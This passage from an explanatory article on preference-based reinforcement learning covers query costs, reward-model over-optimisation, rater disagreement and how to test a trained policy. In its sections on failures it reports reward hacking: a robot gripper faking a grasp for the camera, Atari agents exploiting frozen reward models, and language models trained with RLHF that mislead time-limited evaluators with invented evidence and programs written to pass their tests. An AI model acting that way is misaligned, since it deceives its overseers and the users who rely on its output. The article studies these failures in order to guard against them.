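The loop needs 4,000 fewer answers but adds \$180 of training, so the costs are equal when a is \$180/4,000, or \$0.045. The loop is cheaper above that price.

| Expert | Cost per answer | Loop | One pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor judging short clips, at the 2017 minimum wage | \$0.0072 | \$207 | \$56 |
| Break-even | \$0.045 | \$245 | \$245 |
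| Contractor reading two long replies for 2 minutes, at \$15 an hour | \$0.50 | \$700 | \$2,520 |
| Specialist spending 5 minutes, at \$100 an hour | \$8.33 | \$8,533 | \$41,687 |

The first price comes from Christiano and colleagues' estimate of \$36 for 5,000 answers. The other prices are illustrative. The loop costs about \$33,000 less than the one-pass method with a specialist, but nearly four times as much with a contractor who judges short clips.

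The break-even price depends heavily on how many answers the loop saves. It would fall to \$0.02 if the one-pass method needed 10,000 answers, as the tenfold saving in Asghari's experiment would suggest, and rise to \$0.18 if the method needed only 2,000.

The calculation also assumes that every round starts a full training run, but Christiano's agents kept learning throughout a single run as the answers came in, and Asghari's online method also adjusts existing models instead of training new ones. If the whole loop costs the same as one training run, it is cheaper at any price per answer. The main drawbacks are then that experts must be available during training and that training may be delayed for days until they answer.

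### Which approach to use

For a language model that already writes good replies, DPO or a similar method on fixed pairs is a sensible first attempt, especially if the developers already have many judged pairs. It takes little computing, and training is more stable than with reinforcement learning. At least some of the replies should come from the model itself. If nobody can judge more pairs but computing is available, the developers can fit a reward model to the existing judgements and use it to train the policy on fresh replies, which worked better for Tang's team.

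A robot that starts with random behaviour needs new queries as it learns, because its first clips show little of the behaviour it will eventually produce. The choice between PPL and a reward-based method such as PEBBLE is less clear. PPL suits a small computer and an expert who can keep answering queries throughout training. A reward model is better if the robot can practise far more than the expert can watch, or if its surroundings are likely to change.

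The case for the full loop, with a reward model, refreshed queries and some care in choosing pairs, is stronger when answers are expensive. If the expert is a surgeon, it is worth using many hours of computing to ask fewer questions. If an AI judge answers for a fraction of a cent, asking fewer questions is no longer a reason to run the loop, but fresh replies may still produce a better policy.

A designer who can't run a continuous loop should still refresh the queries a few times. In Lindner's test, four updates brought most of the benefit of 20, and Tang's learners tolerated pairs that were slightly out of date. Someone who can afford 5,000 answers might collect 3,000 before training and 2,000 over two later rounds. The two extra training runs would add \$40 at the prices above and let the expert judge what the policy has learned to do.

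## How the learning goes wrong and how to check the result

Reinforcement learning looks for behaviour with a high predicted reward, but the prediction can be high either because the behaviour is good or because the reward model is wrong. Suppose the delivery robot's reward model estimates distance from how fast the wheels turn. None of the office manager's comparisons showed a robot pushing against a wall with its wheels spinning, so the model hasn't been trained to give this behaviour a low reward. If the robot happens to do this during practice, its predicted reward will rise while it delivers nothing.

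*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern, called *over-optimisation*. Training on a fixed reward model almost always raises the predicted reward, but the true reward rises only for a while and then often falls.

### The frozen-reward test

To test whether agents would exploit their Atari reward models, Ibarz and colleagues stopped updating the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games, even though having a finished reward model from its first step should have made its task easier than the original one. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and its game score collapsed while the predicted reward climbed steeply.

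In the original runs, exploits like these had appeared in the clips, and the expert had marked them down. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. While new answers were still coming in, the score sometimes dipped as the predicted reward rose, especially when some answers were wrong, but the dips were temporary.

The result weakens one argument for reward models. A robot that practises a new route overnight, with no one to answer its queries, is training on a reward model that is no longer being updated. The manager should see clips of the new driving before the robot drives that way around people.

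### How far a policy can safely go

For language models, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The team trained smaller reward models on the labels, optimised policies against them, and watched the gold score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gold score followed

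$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Best-of-n means writing n replies and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. α describes the early gains, and β how quickly the reward model's errors reduce them. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the best-of-n score would peak at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which means choosing among about 1,400 replies. Choosing among more would lower the score. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

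Part of the shortfall arises because choosing replies by predicted score favors those the reward model overrates. If the model's errors are normally distributed and vary as much as the true scores, replies with a predicted score 2 points above average are, on average, only 1 point above average in true score. Errors of this kind shrink the gain but never reverse it. Since the gold score did fall, the reward models must also have been wrong in some other way, perhaps systematically about unusual replies.

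Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Larger policies did not over-optimise more. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Methods without a reward model also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO-type methods, with GPT-4 as the judge.

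Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the gain over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true scores, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given reply is relevant to a new prompt. If p is 0.01, the logarithm is 3.0 for 1,000 comparisons and 7.6 for 100,000. A policy trained on 1,000 comparisons therefore has nothing to gain from a divergence above about 3. A hundred times as many comparisons raise the maximum gain only from 2.5σ to 3.9σ.

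They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the expert and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained 95–99% of the variation in the best gain, although plain log M fitted about as well for the smallest reward models. The experiments selected or reweighted stored replies and trained no policy. Nobody knows p for a real task either, so the formula gives designers a reason to distrust long optimisation on few comparisons, but they can't use it to decide when to stop.

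Refreshing the queries is the most direct remedy for over-optimisation. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with small language models and a larger reward model as the expert. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth it stayed positive. Training the reward model on all the answers so far worked better than using only the latest ones. The gains from further rounds shrank after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

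A designer can also train several reward models and optimise the lowest of their scores. In tests by Wolf and colleagues, this nearly matched pooling all the answers, but only with the larger of two reward model sizes. The method also can't catch an error that all the reward models share.

### Queries about behaviour the policy has abandoned

PEBBLE and similar methods draw their queries from the agent's stored experience. Late in training, most of the stored clips show behaviour the agent has abandoned. If only 10 of 1,000 clips come from the current policy, about one random query in 10,000 compares two of those. Answers about abandoned behaviour may make the reward model more accurate overall, but they do little to improve what the agent does now. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) named this problem.

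In one experiment, an agent had to cross a 10-by-10 square to reach a goal. Whether PEBBLE chose queries at random or by ensemble disagreement, the clips typically came from places the current policy no longer visited. Queries about recent clips produced much better results. Querying outdated clips may be one reason disagreement so often fails to beat random choice. A designer can check for this problem by plotting the queried clips and the policy's latest runs on the same map.

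The remedy, QPA, makes three changes:

- It picks queries at random from the ten or so most recent trajectories.
- It draws half of the agent's practice data from those trajectories too.
- It cuts each judged clip into shorter pieces with the same label, which assumes that the better clip is better throughout.

When a program answered the same number of queries for each method, QPA clearly beat PEBBLE on all six walking, running and standing tasks. Asking about recent clips helped on its own, but QPA also needed recent practice data to succeed. On some tasks, progress stalled once the answers stopped. On-policy methods don't need QPA's focus on recent clips, because they have no older ones to ask about.

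Hu and colleagues also tried drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole store to give the expert more variety, but the results got worse. That is good evidence against this approach for tasks in which an agent can improve steadily from its current behavior. The finding may not hold when the agent first has to drop a bad habit.

### Early mistakes that prevent their own correction

Suppose the robot bumps into the lift doors on its first few trips, so the reward model gives the area around the lift a low score. The robot stops going there. No later clip shows the lift, so the manager can't correct the score, and the robot keeps carrying parcels up the ramp. Disagreement between the reward networks may not reveal the error, because they all learned from the same bumps and may all give the lift a low score. More useful warning signs are queries that all look alike and repeated training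 runs that produce different behavior.

Kadokawa and colleagues describe a related problem, which they call *policy bias*. When each policy is a small update of the last, its behaviour stays close to the previous policy's, even after the reward model has improved. In the DAPPER experiments, the standard method kept producing postures close to those of its earlier policies, while DAPPER's restarts allowed larger changes in posture.

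Restarting also worked best for the language models in the study by Wolf's team. Policies restarted from the initial model kept improving, while those that continued from the previous round over-optimised in the second round and did not recover. Starting each round from a blend of older and newer policies helped on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

A restart requires a full training run and discards whatever the old policy had learned. That is acceptable in a fast simulator but perhaps not for a robot that has to collect its training data by driving. The less demanding precautions described earlier, exploring before the first query and training the reward model before the policy, make an early mistake less likely but can't undo one.

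People can also mislead the agent while trying to help it. In games that require exploration, Ibarz and colleagues' annotators favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This produced what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

### Experts who cannot see what matters

A reward model that predicts the expert's answers perfectly is still misleading if the expert can't see what matters. OpenAI's 2017 account of the backflip also describes a simulated robot that was meant to grasp an object but learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the evaluators. The team solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, but that wouldn't help with problems unrelated to depth.

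Raters who compare video clips can't judge what the clips don't show, such as motor force. The standard scores for simulated robots include a penalty for large motor forces, so Christiano and colleagues removed it from their tests. This made the comparison fairer, but a real robot trained this way could wear out its motors without any rater noticing.

An expert judging text or programs may see everything but lack the time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after reinforcement learning, but correctness barely changed.

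The evaluators were also fooled more often. On questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65%. For programs, the false approval rate rose by 18 percentage points. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others.

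These models are old and small, and the evaluators had limited time. The programming reward was also crude, since a program only had to pass the two simplest tests. Still, the study is a serious warning for anyone who checks a policy by asking people which output they prefer, because a blind test with fresh judgements would have indicated an improvement here.

The best protection is to check a sample of the outputs with a slower, more reliable method, such as a full set of tests, a force sensor or a specialist without a time limit. This is expensive, and some tasks have no such method. Automatic detection is not yet a substitute. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that had been almost perfect at finding deliberately planted flaws in programs, but it did no better than chance on their models.

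### Raters who differ or drift

Suppose two office managers answer equal numbers of queries. The first assigns a bump a penalty of 0.5, and so prefers the 4-metre dash to the 2-metre crawl 82% of the time. The second assigns it a penalty of 4 and prefers the dash 12% of the time. Together they choose the dash in 47% of their answers, so a learner that pools the answers estimates the penalty at about 2.1, which matches neither manager. The robot then crawls, which annoys the first manager. A few more answers from that manager would bring the estimate below 2 and make the robot dash, which would annoy the second.

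A single manager can cause the same trouble by changing their mind, for example after the robot hits a visitor. If the manager starts giving bumps more weight relative to distance, the old answers contradict the new ones. If the manager only becomes stricter in general, comparisons are unaffected, because both clips are marked down equally.

To detect these problems, a designer can give several raters some of the same queries, and repeat some of them to each rater within the session and again weeks later. If a rater's answers to the same query often differ within a session, that suggests the pairs are hard to judge. If they are consistent within the session but change weeks later, that suggests drift. If raters are consistent with themselves but not with each other, they want different things, and more answers won't settle whose wishes the robot should follow. The designer can fit a separate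 reward model for each group of raters, which leaves fewer answers for each model, or decide openly whose judgement counts. To deal with drift, the designer can discard old answers, but this loses what they taught about behaviour that no longer appears in the clips.

### Clues in the way episodes end

A method can also look better than it is if episodes end when the robot falls, as they do in many simulated tasks. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step, whatever it does, earns 50 if it falls after 50 steps and 1,000 if it stays up for 1,000. It will learn to balance without any answers from an expert, and a careless researcher would credit the comparisons. With a reward of −1 at every step, it would learn to fall at once. Comparisons may not determine this constant part of the reward, so ending episodes at a fall can help or harm learning by accident.

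A simple control is to train an agent on a constant reward in the same environment. If it scores well on the true reward, the environment itself is providing information about the task. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by replacing such episode endings with the learned penalty described earlier.

That remedy can make the task harder than intended. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine has to surface for air. When Ibarz and colleagues joined the games into one continuous episode, the penalty at the end of a game was smaller than the value of the extra shooting time, so the agent never learned to surface. It scored about 500 with comparisons and demonstrations, while the same algorithm trained on the true score reached 12,400. The comparisons also did not show how much more rescuing divers is worth than shooting enemies, so the missing endings explain only part of the gap.

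### Do results from simulated experts hold for people?

Most experiments in this field used simulated experts, and the few that also used people had fairly consistent results. On simulated robots, Christiano's team found human answers at least half as useful as a program's. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained on people's answers scored an average of 75.5 across seven robot datasets, compared with 78.6 for policies trained on a program's answers. The largest drop was from 108 to 91, on a two-legged walker. *MENTOR* (2024) reports that human and simulated answers differed in 10–20% of cases, but that agents learned at similar speeds from both on the two tasks tested.

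In the Atari experiments by Ibarz's team, human answers mostly worked about as well as the program's, but they worked better in BeamRider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The annotators got 5–10% of their answers wrong. When the researchers gave the program a similar error rate, performance hardly changed in most games but fell sharply in Montezuma's Revenge.

The annotators also judged play by different criteria from the game score. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which do not affect the score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart.

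For short clips with an obvious outcome, it therefore seems reasonable to expect a result from a simulated expert to hold for people, though learning from people may take up to twice as many answers. There is much less reason to expect this when the task penalizes occasional errors or when people want something other than what the score measures.

Simulated experts are least useful for studying errors that come from judging by appearances, because a program that reads the true reward can't be fooled by a camera angle. A more realistic simulated expert would check what human raters check. Wen's team built one for programming tasks after watching how their evaluators worked. Passing the two simplest tests had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgement, close to the 0.63 between two humans, while actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49. The over-optimisation curves above also come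 from simulated experts. Their general shape probably holds for people, but the true score may peak at a different point.

### Checking the final policy

Accuracy on held-out answers is a poor final test, because those answers are about behaviour from earlier in training. Even a close fit to the answers says little about whether an agent can exploit the reward model. In the Atari experiments, the reward models for Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye came fairly close to the lowest possible training loss, yet new agents exploited them once they were frozen. In Enduro the loss was more than four times the minimum, and the agent still played well. The final policy needs a test of its own:

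1. **Fix the test before looking at any results.** Choose the baseline, the starting states or prompts, the number of comparisons and the treatment of ties. The starting policy is an obvious baseline. A policy that only copies the preferred clips is a harder one.
2. **Collect fresh, blind comparisons.** Run the final policy and the baseline from the same starts. Show the pairs in random order, without saying which is which, to people who did not supply the training answers.
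3. **Test several saved versions from training.** Plot their win rates beside the predicted reward. If the prediction keeps rising while the win rate levels off or falls, go back to the version with the best win rate. Then test that version again with new comparisons, since the best of several noisy results is usually partly luck.
4. **Check a sample by a slower method.** This is the only step that would have caught the problem Wen's team found.
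5. **Repeat the whole training run with different random seeds.**

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends prompts designed to provoke failures, along with separate safety tests. These matter because ordinary comparisons seldom reveal rare but serious failures.

The number of comparisons depends on the size of the difference. Suppose people really prefer the new policy 60% of the time. With 20 comparisons, the expected result is 12 wins, but two equally good policies would produce 12 or more wins a quarter of the time. With 100 comparisons, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about half the time. To detect a true win rate p with 80% probability, the designer needs about

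$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

| True win rate | Blind comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 200 |
| 70% | 50 |

If raters answer at random a fifth of the time, a true preference rate of 60% falls to 58%, and the number of judgements needed rises from about 200 to 300. The formula also assumes independent answers, and 200 judgements of the same ten clips provide far less information than 200 judgements of different ones.

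These comparisons test one trained policy, and another run of the same method may turn out differently. Suppose win rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A thousand comparisons on one seed then estimate the method's average win rate with a standard error of about 10 points, while 200 comparisons on each of five seeds reduce it to about 5. Anyone who wants to recommend the method to others therefore needs to test several seeds, but someone who will only ever use one policy should make all the comparisons on that policy.
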